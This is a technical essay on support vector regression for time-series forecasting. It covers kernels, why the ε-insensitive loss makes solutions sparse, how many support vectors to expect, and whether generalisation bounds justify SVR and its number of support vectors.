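Whether an observation is a support vector also depends on the form of the function being fitted. If the function in the example may include a constant, the solution with C = 1 becomes f(x) = 0.3x + 1.2. The first and third points are now the support vectors, with coefficients −0.15 and 0.15, and the second point, which alone determined the earlier fit, is no longer one.

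The cap on the coefficients also limits the effect of outliers. At C = 0.2 in the version without a constant, replacing the target 2.2 by 22 leaves w at 0.7, because the point was already outside the tube and its coefficient cannot exceed 0.2. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that small movements of a target outside the tube never change the fit. Outlying points stay in training with the largest coefficient allowed, while well-fitted points drop out. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, a 2026 introduction for materials scientists, describes nearly the reverse, presenting the idea behind SVR as excluding outlying points from training.

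### Kernels

So far the functions have been linear in the lags. The dual contains the inputs only in the products ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩, and replacing these with a kernel k(xᵢ, xⱼ), a measure of similarity between two inputs, makes the method non-linear. For the lag vectors (3, 5) and (5, 4) from the six-number series used earlier, the product is 3 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 35, and the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩² gives 35² = 1,225. Expanding each vector into the three features x₁², √2 x₁x₂ and x₂² and taking the ordinary product gives the same number. SVR with this kernel therefore fits quadratic functions of the lags without computing the features. This saves much more computation in bigger problems. Smola and Schölkopf count about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ features for products of seven inputs chosen from 784, as in recognising small images.

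A valid kernel has to equal an ordinary product in some feature space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. With 2σ² = 10, the lag vectors (3, 5) and (5, 4) have a similarity of 0.61, and (3, 5) and (6, 8) one of 0.17. The fitted function becomes

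f(x) = Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

SVR forecasts the next value of a series by comparing the latest lag vector with each support vector and adding up the support vectors' coefficients, weighted by similarity. Past lag vectors with a zero coefficient do not affect the forecast, however closely they resemble the latest one. The time a forecast takes is proportional to the number of support vectors.

The kernel also defines the norm that SVR penalises. Apart from the constant b, it is

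‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

so "flat" now means flat in the feature space, and the same C can allow quite different functions under different kernels. A narrow Gaussian kernel lets the function bend sharply between neighbouring inputs. A very wide one makes it rigid, and in experiments by Schölkopf and colleagues the function then underfitted and the tube had to widen to hold the same share of the points. The user must therefore choose C, ε and the kernel with its width, and in practice usually does so by testing on held-out data.

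### The loss, not the penalty, makes the solution sparse

The kernel expansion does not by itself explain why some coefficients are zero, because minimising any training loss plus an increasing function of the norm gives a solution of the form Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x). Any candidate function is the sum of a part built from the kernels at the training inputs and a part orthogonal to them. The orthogonal part increases the norm without changing the predictions at the training inputs, so the minimiser has no orthogonal part. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved this for squared loss in 1970, before SVR existed.

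Ridge regression is the standard method that combines squared loss with a penalty on squared weights. *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026) describes linear SVR as using the same penalty and changing only the loss. In Evgeniou and colleagues' comparison of the kernel versions, the two methods share the penalty and the form of the solution, but only SVR's solution is sparse.

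The slope of the loss explains the difference. Squared loss has a slope proportional to the error, so each coefficient is a constant times that point's error (Suykens, De Brabanter and colleagues, 2002, *Weighted least squares support vector machines*). It is zero only if the function passes through the point. For the three points above, minimising ½w² + ½Σrᵢ² gives w = 0.88 and coefficients of 0.12, 0.44 and −0.04. Removing even the third point, which the function misses by only 0.04, would change w to 0.90. The least-squares fit also does not cap an outlier's influence. With the weight on errors reduced to 0.2, replacing 2.2 by 22 raises w from 0.69 to 2.78.

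Suykens and colleagues restore some sparsity by deleting the points with the smallest coefficients, typically 5 per cent at a time, and refitting until performance worsens. Unlike in SVR, each deletion changes the function.

In classification, the fraction of training points that become support vectors also depends on the loss. Steinwart (2003) proved in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* that, with a Gaussian kernel, this fraction in the standard classifier tends to twice the lowest attainable error rate. With squared loss instead of the standard loss, it tends to 1.

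For regression, Vapnik designed the ε-insensitive loss to obtain sparse solutions like those of his classifier. This sparsity depends on the loss having a flat section of nonzero width. At ε = 0 the loss is the absolute error, whose slope is +1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With C = 1, the three-point example then gives w ≈ 0.867 and coefficients of 1, 1 and about −0.71. The function passes exactly through the third point, but that point is still a support vector because a point on the edge of a zero-width tube can have any coefficient between −C and C.

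In the dual, ε sets the strength of the penalty ε Σ|βᵢ|, which grows in proportion to the size of each coefficient. Penalties of this form are a standard way to push coefficients to exactly zero. Statisticians often apply one to the weights of the input variables to find out which variables matter. SVR applies it to the coefficients of the training points, so a sparse solution may use few past windows but still depend on every lag within them.

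### How many support vectors to expect

In 2008, Steinwart and Christmann, in *Sparsity of SVMs that use the ε-insensitive loss*, worked out what fraction of the training points become support vectors in large samples. The optimality conditions imply that every point with an error larger than ε is a support vector and that no point with an error smaller than ε is one. The fraction of support vectors is therefore the fraction of errors larger than ε, apart from points whose error is exactly ε. As the number of training points grows, the fitted function converges, and the fraction of errors larger than ε approaches the probability of such an error.

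Suppose that each target is a function of the input plus noise, and that the training pairs are independent. Suppose also that the noise has the same distribution at every input, with a continuous density that is symmetric about a single peak at zero and positive at ε, and that the kernel is bounded and its functions are able to approximate any reasonable target function. Then, as the training set grows, the fraction of training points that are support vectors tends to the probability that the noise exceeds ε in size, whatever the shape of the function being estimated. For Gaussian noise, this probability is about 62 per cent when ε is half a standard deviation, 32 per cent when it is one standard deviation and 5 per cent when it is two.

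With 10,000 pairs and ε at one standard deviation, one should thus expect about 3,200 support vectors, and with 20,000 pairs about 6,300. More data do not reduce the proportion of training points that become support vectors. The number of support vectors grows more slowly than the sample only if the noise never exceeds ε. Smola and Schölkopf had already warned that noise undermines the use of SVR to compress data by storing only the support vectors.

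When the primal problem sums the slacks, the theorem also requires C to shrink faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n as the sample size n grows. A forecaster who keeps C fixed as the series grows does not meet these conditions. The finite-sample version of the theorem is weak at ordinary sample sizes. If the problem is written with the average loss instead, the penalty is λ‖f‖², where λ = 1/(2Cn). For λ = 0.1, and with the edge of the tube located to within 0.1, the probability stated in the theorem reaches 95 per cent only at about 650,000 pairs.

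### The price in accuracy

A wide tube gives few support vectors, but it also discards information about where the centre of the data lies. If the prediction at some input moves a small distance t above the true centre of the noise, the loss falls by t for targets far above the tube and rises by t for those far below it. With symmetric noise, these changes cancel. Targets well inside the tube have zero loss before and after the move. The increase in expected loss therefore comes only from targets near the two edges, so it depends on how much noise there is near ±ε.

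Steinwart and Christmann turn this into an inequality. If q is the density of the noise and f* the true median of the target at each input, then

average |f − f*| ≤ √(2/q(ε)) · √(excess risk),

where the excess risk is the amount by which the expected ε-insensitive loss of f exceeds the lowest attainable value, and may be at most ε²/2. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and an excess risk of 0.01, the inequality gives the following limits.

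| ε | Limiting fraction of support vectors | Limit on the average distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.61 |

Raising ε from half a standard deviation to one halves the number of support vectors and weakens the guarantee only a little. Raising it from one to two makes the guarantee more than twice as weak. Since these guarantees are upper limits, the actual loss of accuracy may be smaller. Steinwart and Christmann conclude that moderate values of ε can combine reasonable accuracy with reasonable sparsity.

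Their earlier paper, *How SVMs can estimate quantiles and the median*, covers the extreme case of no noise near ±ε. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and ε is 1.5, a prediction can be wrong by up to 0.5 without any loss. The true function and its close neighbours then all have zero loss, so the norm penalty selects the flattest, as it did among the values of w from 0.85 to 1.03 in the three-point example. These conditions also produce the sparsest solutions.

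### Setting the fraction in advance

A forecaster seldom knows the size of the noise beforehand, and so cannot tell how many support vectors a given ε will produce. Schölkopf and colleagues introduced a variant, ν-SVR, in which the user chooses a fraction ν between 0 and 1 and the optimisation finds ε:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C (νε + (1/n) Σ (ξᵢ + ξᵢ*)).

The constraints are as before, with ε ≥ 0 added. Widening the tube by one unit now adds Cν to the objective and reduces the slack of every point outside. If the resulting ε is positive, the sizes of the coefficients add up to Cν. No single coefficient can exceed C/n, so at least a fraction ν of the points must be support vectors. Each point outside the tube has a coefficient of size C/n, so at most a fraction ν of the points can lie outside. For independent data with smoothly distributed noise, both fractions tend to ν as n grows.

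Schölkopf and colleagues checked this on a wavy curve with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, setting ν = 0.2.

| Training points | Outside the tube | Support vectors | ε found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 10% | 28% | 0.22 |
| 200 | 18% | 23% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 21% | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 0.26 |

The result also agrees with Steinwart and Christmann's formula. Gaussian noise exceeds 1.28 standard deviations in absolute value with probability 20 per cent, and 1.28 × 0.2 is 0.26. A few hundred points brought the result close to the limit here, far fewer than the finite-sample theorem requires.

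If ν-SVR arrives at a certain ε, ordinary SVR with that ε and the same C gives the same solution. But ν-SVR automatically adapts the tube to the noise. In the same experiment, raising the standard deviation of the noise to 1 widened the tube to 1.19.

Schölkopf and colleagues also calculated which ν gives the most precise estimates in large samples. For Gaussian noise it is 0.54, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.6 standard deviations, so more than half the points become support vectors. For Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, the best ν is 1 and the best ε is 0, so the solution is not sparse. For noise with thinner tails than the Gaussian, the best ν is smaller. Schölkopf and colleagues derived these results for estimating a single constant, and they caution that regression is not quite the same problem.

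Their tests on real data show a similar compromise. They used 506 records of Boston house prices, on a scale up to 50, and averaged the squared test error over 100 random splits into 481 training and 25 test records.

| ε | Support vectors | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.3 |
| 1 | 60% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 9.7 |
| 5 | 10% | 13.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 34.3 |

The error was lowest when 40 per cent of the points were support vectors, and almost four times as high at the widest tube. When the experimenters set ν instead of ε, every value from 0.1 to 0.5 gave an error between 8.7 and 10.0. At ν = 0.2, 40 per cent of the points were support vectors, twice the lower bound.

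## Whether support vector regression minimises a bound on future error

The best argument for premise 2 uses the norm to arrange functions into nested classes. For a given kernel, the ball of radius Λ contains all functions with ‖f‖ ≤ Λ. Balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on each contain the smaller ones, and a forecaster can list them before seeing any data. A forecaster who found the lowest training error in each ball and then chose the ball with the lowest bound would be doing SRM as Vapnik defined it. Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio (1999), in *A unified framework for Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines*, connect this procedure to SVR by using a Lagrange multiplier to replace the limit on the norm with a multiple of ‖f‖² added to the training error. Each value of C therefore corresponds to a ball.

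The earlier fit of f(x) = wx to three points illustrates the correspondence. The norm of this function is |w|, and C = 0.05, 0.2 and 1 gave w = 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85. Each solution has the lowest training error of any function in the smallest ball that contains it. As the ball grows, the total loss outside the tube falls from 2.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.

SVR carries out SRM in this way only if larger balls have larger capacity, as defined in some theorem that bounds future error, and the chosen C gives the ball with the smallest bound under that theorem.

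### Infinite VC dimension

The classical bound fails the first requirement. Burges proved that classifiers with a Gaussian kernel have infinite VC dimension. If the inputs are far apart compared with the width of the kernel, each is similar only to itself, so a weighted sum of kernels centred on them can take any combination of signs at those inputs. The same is true within a bounded region if the kernel can be arbitrarily narrow.

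Limiting the norm does not make the VC dimension finite, as Evgeniou and Pontil (1999) proved for SVR's own loss in *On the Vγ Dimension for Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. Suppose that N inputs all have the target ε. A function value just above zero then causes no loss, and a value just below zero causes a small one. With a Gaussian kernel, there is a function for every pattern of such values. Because VC dimension does not depend on the size of the values, they can be small enough to keep the norm within any positive limit, whatever N is, so even the ball of radius 0.001 has infinite VC dimension.

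For a kernel with finitely many features, the VC dimension of a ball is of the order of the number of features, whatever the ball's radius. In both cases all the balls have the same VC dimension, so Evgeniou and colleagues conclude that the standard form of SRM cannot use them.

### Capacity at a given scale

The proof depends on counting even arbitrarily small variations. Suppose again that the inputs are so far apart that a Gaussian kernel gives them almost no similarity. A function that takes the values +γ and −γ at N such inputs has a norm of about γ√N. If the norm can be at most 10, the function can take these values at up to 10,000 inputs when γ is 0.1, but at only 400 when γ is 0.5.

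The fat-shattering dimension measures capacity at a chosen scale γ. It is defined like the pseudo-dimension, except that the function must lie at least γ above or below each point's threshold. For functions with norm at most Λ and a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ κ², it is at most (Λκ/γ)². *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, by Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, quotes this bound for linear functions in feature space. A Gaussian kernel has κ = 1.

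Evgeniou and Pontil extended the idea to regression with a closely related measure, the Vγ dimension, which applies to the losses and uses one threshold for all points. For SVR's loss and targets between −1 and 1, they show that this dimension is at most 5(κ² + 1)(Λ² + 1)/γ². This bound is finite at every scale and grows with the radius. Alon and colleagues proved that, for bounded losses, the worst gap between training error and risk vanishes as n grows, whatever the distribution, if and only if the dimension is finite at every scale.

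So norm balls form a structure, but measuring them this way gives a very loose bound. To keep the gap below 0.1, the theorem uses a scale of about 0.1/48, or 0.002. With Λ = 10 and κ = 1, the limit on the dimension is then about 230 million, which is too large to be useful for a training set of 10,000 pairs. Evgeniou and colleagues also judge that such bounds have no practical use.

### Rademacher complexity

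Another measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, gives much tighter bounds and has a short derivation. Each training input xᵢ is assigned an independent random sign sᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The function f in the class that best agrees with the signs is the one with the largest average (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ). The Rademacher complexity of the class is the expected value of this largest average. Because the signs are noise, the complexity is high only if the class can fit noise. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed a penalty of this kind for SRM and noted that penalties based on VC dimension are conservative upper bounds for it.

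For a norm ball, the calculation takes a few lines. In feature space, f(xᵢ) is the product of f and the vector k(xᵢ, ·) that represents the input xᵢ. The sum Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) is therefore the product of f with the single vector v = Σ sᵢ k(xᵢ, ·). It is largest when f points in the direction of v and has the full length Λ, so

max (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) = (Λ/n) ‖v‖,  where ‖v‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢsⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For i ≠ j, the product sᵢsⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so these terms have an expected value of zero. The remaining terms, k(xᵢ, xᵢ), add up to at most nκ². Since the expected length of v is at most the square root of its expected squared length, it is at most κ√n. The Rademacher complexity of the ball is therefore at most Λκ/√n.

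The next step, from complexity to risk, uses the imaginary second sample from the proof of the classical bound. The expected worst gap between risk and training error is at most the expected worst difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th pairs of the two samples on a coin toss multiplies the i-th term of this difference by a random sign, without changing the distribution of the worst difference. Each sample then contributes one Rademacher complexity, so the expected worst gap is at most twice that complexity.

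Strictly, this is the complexity of the losses and not of the functions. But a standard result, the contraction lemma, states that a loss whose slope never exceeds 1 cannot increase the complexity. SVR's loss meets this condition for every ε. Hence

expected worst gap ≤ 2Λκ/√n.

With Λ = 10, κ = 1 and n = 10,000, the capacity term is 0.20 in the units of the target. *crash course on learning theory part 2* (2015) gives the same expression for classifiers, with κ = 1.

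A bound that holds with probability 1 − η has a further term, M√(ln(1/η)/(2n)), where M is the largest possible loss. If the forecaster caps the loss at 1, this term adds 0.012 at 95 per cent confidence. Including a constant b between −1 and 1 would add another 0.02.

Neither the number of lags nor the kernel width appears in the formula, although the width affects the norm of the fitted function. With a Gaussian kernel, κ is 1 for both five lags and 500. Doubling the radius doubles the capacity term, and quadrupling the sample size halves it. A bound based on the norm therefore holds for independent pairs even though Gaussian kernels have infinite VC dimension.

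### Margins that depend on the data

The original argument for classifiers relied on the margin and contained a gap. A support vector classifier separates two classes with a hyperplane in the middle of the widest strip that contains no training points. The strip has width M = 2/‖w‖, so a small norm means a wide margin. The argument was that if the data lie in a ball of diameter D, hyperplanes with a margin of at least M have a VC dimension of at most about D²/M² + 1, so maximising the margin minimises the bound. However, SRM requires the user to fix the function classes before seeing the data, whereas the training points determine whether a strip is empty. Burges describes the original argument as flawed for this reason.

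Burges also constructed a family of classifiers, called gap-tolerant classifiers, for which the argument does work. Each consists of a ball and a strip. It assigns classes only to points inside the ball and outside the strip, and all other points count as correct. In the plane, with a ball of diameter 2, such classifiers can shatter three points if the minimum allowed strip width is 1.5 or less, only two if it is between 1.5 and 2, and only one if it is 2 or more.

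The user can therefore arrange these classifiers into nested classes in advance. Burges proves in an appendix that a VC bound holds for them if the chosen classifier assigns a class to every training point. But a real support vector machine must also classify new points that fall inside the strip, and counting those points as errors would raise the VC dimension enough to make the bound useless. Burges therefore regards the construction as good evidence for large margins, but not as proof that support vector machines carry out SRM.

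Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, found a gap in a proof in Vapnik's 1998 book, *Statistical Learning Theory*. One theorem in the book bounds the VC dimension of large-margin hyperplanes, but it requires the margin to exclude both the training points and a "working sample", the inputs the user will later want predictions for. A later theorem, which most references seem to use, omits the working sample, yet its proof relies on the earlier theorem. Mount concludes that the later theorem may be true but that the book does not prove it. Including the working sample would also mean retraining the classifier for every new input. A forecaster could not supply the working sample, because future lag vectors contain values that do not exist yet.

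Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, repaired the argument by extending SRM to classes chosen in response to the data. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini quote the version for margins. If a classifier makes no training errors and all its outputs are at least γ from the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − η its error rate is at most

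(2/n) [k log₂(8en/k) log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/η)],

where k is a limit on the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/8. The function class stays fixed, and the user reads off the scale after training. To allow for this, the proof covers many scales at once.

The repair is rigorous, but the bound it gives can be too loose to be informative. With inputs no further than 1 from the origin, weights of length 1, γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, k is 256 and the bound on the error rate is about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* later removed a factor of (log n)² from the bound and reduced the constants considerably. Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002), in *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, developed a general theory of such classes and proved that SRM over them is consistent.

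Regression largely avoids the problem. SVR has no strip in which its output is undefined, since every forecast has a loss. A norm ball also contains the same functions whatever the data. With a Gaussian kernel, κ is known in advance too. With a linear kernel, κ is the length of the longest possible lag vector, so the forecaster must assume a limit on future values. That assumption is hard to justify for a series that trends upwards.

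Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini extended the margin technique to regression. They bound the probability that a new error exceeds some size θ, using the amounts by which training errors exceed θ − γ. The quantity θ − γ corresponds to ε, and they suggest using the bound to choose the width of the tube.

### Choosing C

The data still determine which ball contains the solution. Evgeniou and Pontil (1999) point out in *A note on the generalization performance of kernel classifiers with margin* that a bound for one ball requires a radius fixed in advance, while users of support vector machines fix the penalty and learn the norm only after training. In the three-point example with C = 0.2, entering every point twice raises w from 0.70 to 0.80 because SVR adds up the slacks instead of averaging them. The average loss of every function stays the same.

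The solution is to make the bound hold for many radii at once. Evgeniou and Pontil cite a result by Bartlett that does this for classifiers by adding a term that grows with the logarithm of the norm. For the Rademacher bound, one can use the radii 1.1, 1.1², 1.1³ and so on, giving the j-th radius a failure probability of η/(j(j + 1)). The smallest ball containing a function with norm 10 is then the 25th, which has radius 10.8. With the loss capped at 1, the amount added to the training error rises from 0.21 to 0.24.

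A valid bound therefore exists for whatever function SVR produces, but SVR does not necessarily minimise it. Dividing the SVR objective by Cn gives

R̂(f) + ‖f‖²/(2Cn),

while the bound, apart from its smaller terms, is

R̂(f) + 2κ‖f‖/√n.

Both expressions increase with the norm, so the minimiser of each has the lowest training error in some ball. As C varies, SVR's solutions include the function that minimises the bound, or come arbitrarily close to it if that function is zero. To reach it, the two penalties must have the same slope at the solution, which requires

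C = ‖f‖/(2κ√n).

For a norm of 10 and 10,000 pairs, this gives C = 0.05. With C = 1, a common default, the penalty's slope at a solution with norm 10 is only one twentieth of the bound's. The slopes match only at a norm of 200, where the capacity term is 4.

Evgeniou and colleagues suggest trying several values of C and picking one by a method such as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. They do not recommend choosing C from a bound, because the available bounds were too loose and solving the constrained problem for many balls is difficult. They therefore describe SVR as an approximation to an extended form of SRM. When they wrote, it was still a conjecture that the extended procedure itself approaches the lowest attainable risk. A function fitted with C chosen by cross-validation still has a bound, but it is chosen for its low error on held-out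 data and generally does not have the lowest bound.

Similar questions arise for the kernel width and ε. Each width defines its own family of balls, so a forecaster who compares 20 widths needs a bound that holds for all of them. This adds little to the bound, since the confidence term rises only from 0.012 to 0.017 in the example with fixed Λ.

The choice of ε is harder, because a wider tube reduces the loss of every function. Minimising the bound over ε would select a tube wide enough to contain all the data, with a constant function in the middle. Bounds for different values of ε can be compared only once they are converted to a common loss. Since |r| ≤ |r|_ε + ε, adding ε to each bound gives a bound on the expected absolute error.

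### Stability and consistency

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, derived a bound for the penalised problem directly, without referring to a ball. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one training pair changes the loss on any possible observation by at most β. For SVR without the constant b, they prove

β ≤ κ²/(2λn),

where λ = 1/(2Cn) is again the weight of ‖f‖². In terms of C, this is simply β ≤ Cκ², which fits with the cap of C on the coefficient of each training point.

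Replacing one pair can then change the gap between risk and training error by at most 4β + M/n, where M is again the largest loss. A standard inequality for functions of independent observations keeps the gap close to its expected value, which is at most 2β. With probability at least 1 − η,

R ≤ R̂ + 2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

For targets between 0 and 1, κ = 1, n = 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, Bousquet and Elisseeff's formula for SVR adds the following amounts to the training error.

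| λ | C | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.6 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 493 |

A constant forecast of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5 here, so the bound is informative only for very small C. The Rademacher bound is tighter at λ = 0.1. SVR's solution cannot have a higher objective value than the zero function, which limits its norm to 1/√λ, or about 3.2, and the bound then adds about 0.1.

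The stability bound has the advantage of applying to the problem as SVR solves it, with C fixed in advance. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, Bousquet and Elisseeff stress that such bounds depend on how the algorithm searches the class, not on the class's complexity. But SVR does not minimise this bound either. For a given λ, the bound adds the same amount to the training error for every training set, so minimising the bound would mean minimising training error alone. An algorithm that did so would lose the stability on which the bound depends.

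Consistency theorems offer a different justification, in the limit of infinitely many observations. Evgeniou and colleagues show that minimising training error over a fixed ball of functions is consistent, meaning that the risk approaches the lowest risk in that ball. For the risk to approach the lowest of any function, the ball must grow with the sample, but not too fast.

For targets between 0 and B, the norm of SVR's solution is at most √(B/λ), so the capacity term in the Rademacher bound is at most 2κ√(B/(λn)). This tends to zero if λn grows without limit, so λ can shrink as long as it does so more slowly than 1/n. If λ does tend to zero, so does the penalty on any function with a finite norm. SVR's risk then approaches the lowest attainable, provided that such functions can approximate every reasonable forecasting rule. In terms of C, the conditions are that C tends to zero while Cn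 grows without limit. If C stays at 1, with B = κ = 1, the bound on the capacity term stays at 2.8 however long the series becomes.

### Ridge regression and weight decay

None of these justifications is specific to SVR. Evgeniou and colleagues apply the same argument to kernel ridge regression and conclude that it can implement SRM in the same sense. The balls and their Rademacher complexity are the same, and only the slope of the loss differs. The slope of the squared loss is twice the error, so if errors cannot exceed 1, the capacity term doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, on the scale of squared errors. Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability result also covers ridge regression, and for targets between 0 and 1 the limit on β is four times the limit for SVR.

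SVR does have an advantage over squared loss when errors can be large. If they can reach 10, the squared loss has a slope of up to 20, while the slope of SVR's loss never exceeds 1. But absolute loss with the same penalty has the same advantage, because it is SVR's loss with ε = 0 and the capacity term does not depend on ε. The tube and the sparse solution it produces therefore do not improve the bound.

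Neural networks with weight decay, one of Vapnik's examples of SRM, also have a structure based on norms. The result by Bartlett that Evgeniou and Pontil cite comes from a 1998 paper on neural networks, whose title states that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. Because the training problem for neural networks is not convex, training may miss the lowest value of the penalised objective, and a given penalty need not correspond to a ball. But a bound that holds for every function in a class also holds for whichever one training finds.

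The contrast that forecasting papers draw between support vector regression and methods that minimise only training error applies just to methods without a penalty, and some of those have guarantees too. Ordinary least squares on five lags has no penalty, but its functions have a pseudo-dimension of only 6, so the classical theory also bounds its risk when the pairs are independent and the loss is bounded.

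## Whether few support vectors mean good predictions

The Rademacher and stability bounds do not include the number of support vectors. Premise 3, that having few support vectors is further evidence of good generalisation, rests on a separate argument by Vapnik about the effect of deleting a training point.

### Deleting one point at a time

Leave-one-out testing removes each training point in turn, trains a support vector classifier on the rest, and tests it on the removed point. If the removed point was not a support vector in the original classifier, retraining leaves the classifier unchanged. The point is then classified correctly, because points with zero coefficients lie on the right side of the margin. Only support vectors can be misclassified, so the fraction of errors is at most the fraction of support vectors.

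For independent pairs, each deleted point is a fresh test case for a classifier trained on n − 1 others. Averaging over all possible training sets gives

E[risk after training on n − 1 points] ≤ E[number of support vectors]/n.

A classifier that typically has 500 support vectors among 10,000 points thus has an expected error rate of at most 5 per cent. The bound does not involve the VC dimension or a norm, so it holds even for a Gaussian kernel. But it does not limit the risk of any particular trained classifier. Mount points out that the expectation is over both the training and the test data.

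### The same argument for regression

In SVR, a point with a zero coefficient has an error of at most ε, and deleting it leaves the function unchanged. The bound therefore becomes

E[P(|y − f(x)| > ε)] ≤ E[number of support vectors]/n,

where f is again trained on n − 1 points, with C and ε fixed.

For SVR this bound is very nearly an equality, because almost every support vector falls outside the new tube when it is left out of training. Let f be the function trained on all the points and f′ the function trained without point i. Let J be the SVR objective without point i, so that the full objective is J plus C times the loss on point i. If f′ differs from f, then f′ has the lower J and f has the lower full objective, so f′ must have the larger loss on point i. That loss is therefore positive, which means the point lies outside the new tube. Deleting a support vector almost always changes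 the function, except in ties, such as when a duplicate of the point takes over its coefficient.

In the three-point example with C = 1, deleting the only support vector lowers w to 0.7, and the function then misses that point by 0.8, more than the ε of 0.5. Each of the other two points stays inside the tube when it is deleted, so the fraction of points missed equals the fraction that are support vectors, one in three.

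The number of support vectors thus measures how often new targets will fall outside the tube. In *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, Campi and Garatti (2020) count the points on or outside the tube in a single training set and use that count to derive upper and lower limits on the probability that a new target will fall outside it. In their example, SVR fitted 2,000 noisy observations of a wavy curve, and 105 points, or 5.25 per cent, were on or outside the tube. The probability of a miss was between 3.2 and 8 per cent, with a confidence of 99.99 per cent. They repeated the experiment 200 times, testing each function on 10,000 new points, and each function's miss rate was within its limits.

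This is useful to a forecaster who wants an interval with a known failure rate, if the observations are independent, but it does not limit the size of a miss. In the three-point example, the outlier of 22 left the fit and its support vectors unchanged but raised the error at that point from 0.8 to 20.6.

### Widening the tube

The bound also agrees with the large-sample fraction of support vectors that Steinwart and Christmann derived, since even the true function would miss that share of new targets by more than ε. At the same ε, fewer support vectors mean fewer misses, so the number of support vectors can be informative when comparing two kernels. It is not informative across different values of ε, because fewer errors count as misses when the tube is wider. The bound is lowest when the tube holds all the data around a constant function, which has no support vectors.

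One can try to correct for this by converting the bound to absolute error. If no error exceeds M, the expected absolute error is at most ε + (M − ε) P(|y − f(x)| > ε). One can check this with the Boston house price tests of Schölkopf and colleagues, described earlier. Prices in that data go up to 50, so M is 50 if the forecasts are kept between 0 and 50. The table uses the observed fractions of support vectors in place of their expected values.

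| ε | Limit on the probability of a miss | Limit on the mean absolute error | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 60% | 30.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 21.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 10% | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 14.0 | 34.3 |

Choosing ε by the converted bound gives ε = 5, where the squared test error is about 50% higher than at the best value, ε = 2. As ε rises from 2 to 5, the bound falls by more than half while the forecasts get worse.

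### Sample compression

Sample compression is a more general theory that links small subsets of the data to good predictions. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced it in 1986, and *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) describes it as a way to understand generalisation through the amount of data needed to specify a predictor. A sample compression scheme selects at most k of the n training points, then rebuilds a predictor from those points alone.

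The bound follows from treating the unselected points as a test set. If someone had named the k points in advance, the remaining n − k would be fresh data, and a predictor with risk r would make no errors on them with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Because the selection depends on the training data, the union bound has to cover every possible set of k points. For n = 10,000, k = 100 and 95 per cent confidence, a predictor that makes no errors on the other 9,900 points has a risk of at most 5.7 per cent.

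Support vector machines allow a better bound because they are stable schemes, meaning that deleting any of the unselected points leaves the predictor unchanged. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, used this to shorten the list of sets to be covered. Divide the data into 2k blocks. Any k points lie in some collection of k blocks, and there are fewer than 4ᵏ such collections. Training on the right collection gives the same predictor as training on everything, which leaves about half the data as a test set. In the version by Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, which allows k to depend on the data, a classifier without training errors has

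R(f) ≤ (2/(n − 2k)) [k ln 4 + ln((k + 1)(k + 2)/η)].

In the same example this is 3.1 per cent.

Noisy regression requires a version that permits training errors. Hanneke and Kontorovich show that the gap between risk and training error is then at most

√[(4/(n − 2k)) (k ln 4 + ln(4(k + 1)(k + 2)/η))].

They state this limit for losses of 0 or 1, such as whether a target falls outside the tube. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, so it also works for SVR's own loss capped at 1. But k is now the number of support vectors, which grows in proportion to n when the noise can exceed ε. If more than about 13 per cent of the points are support vectors, the limit on the gap exceeds 1 for every sample size. At 5 per cent, it never falls below 0.55. By contrast, the Rademacher term for functions with a norm of at most 10 falls from 0.20 at 10,000 pairs to 0.02 at a million.

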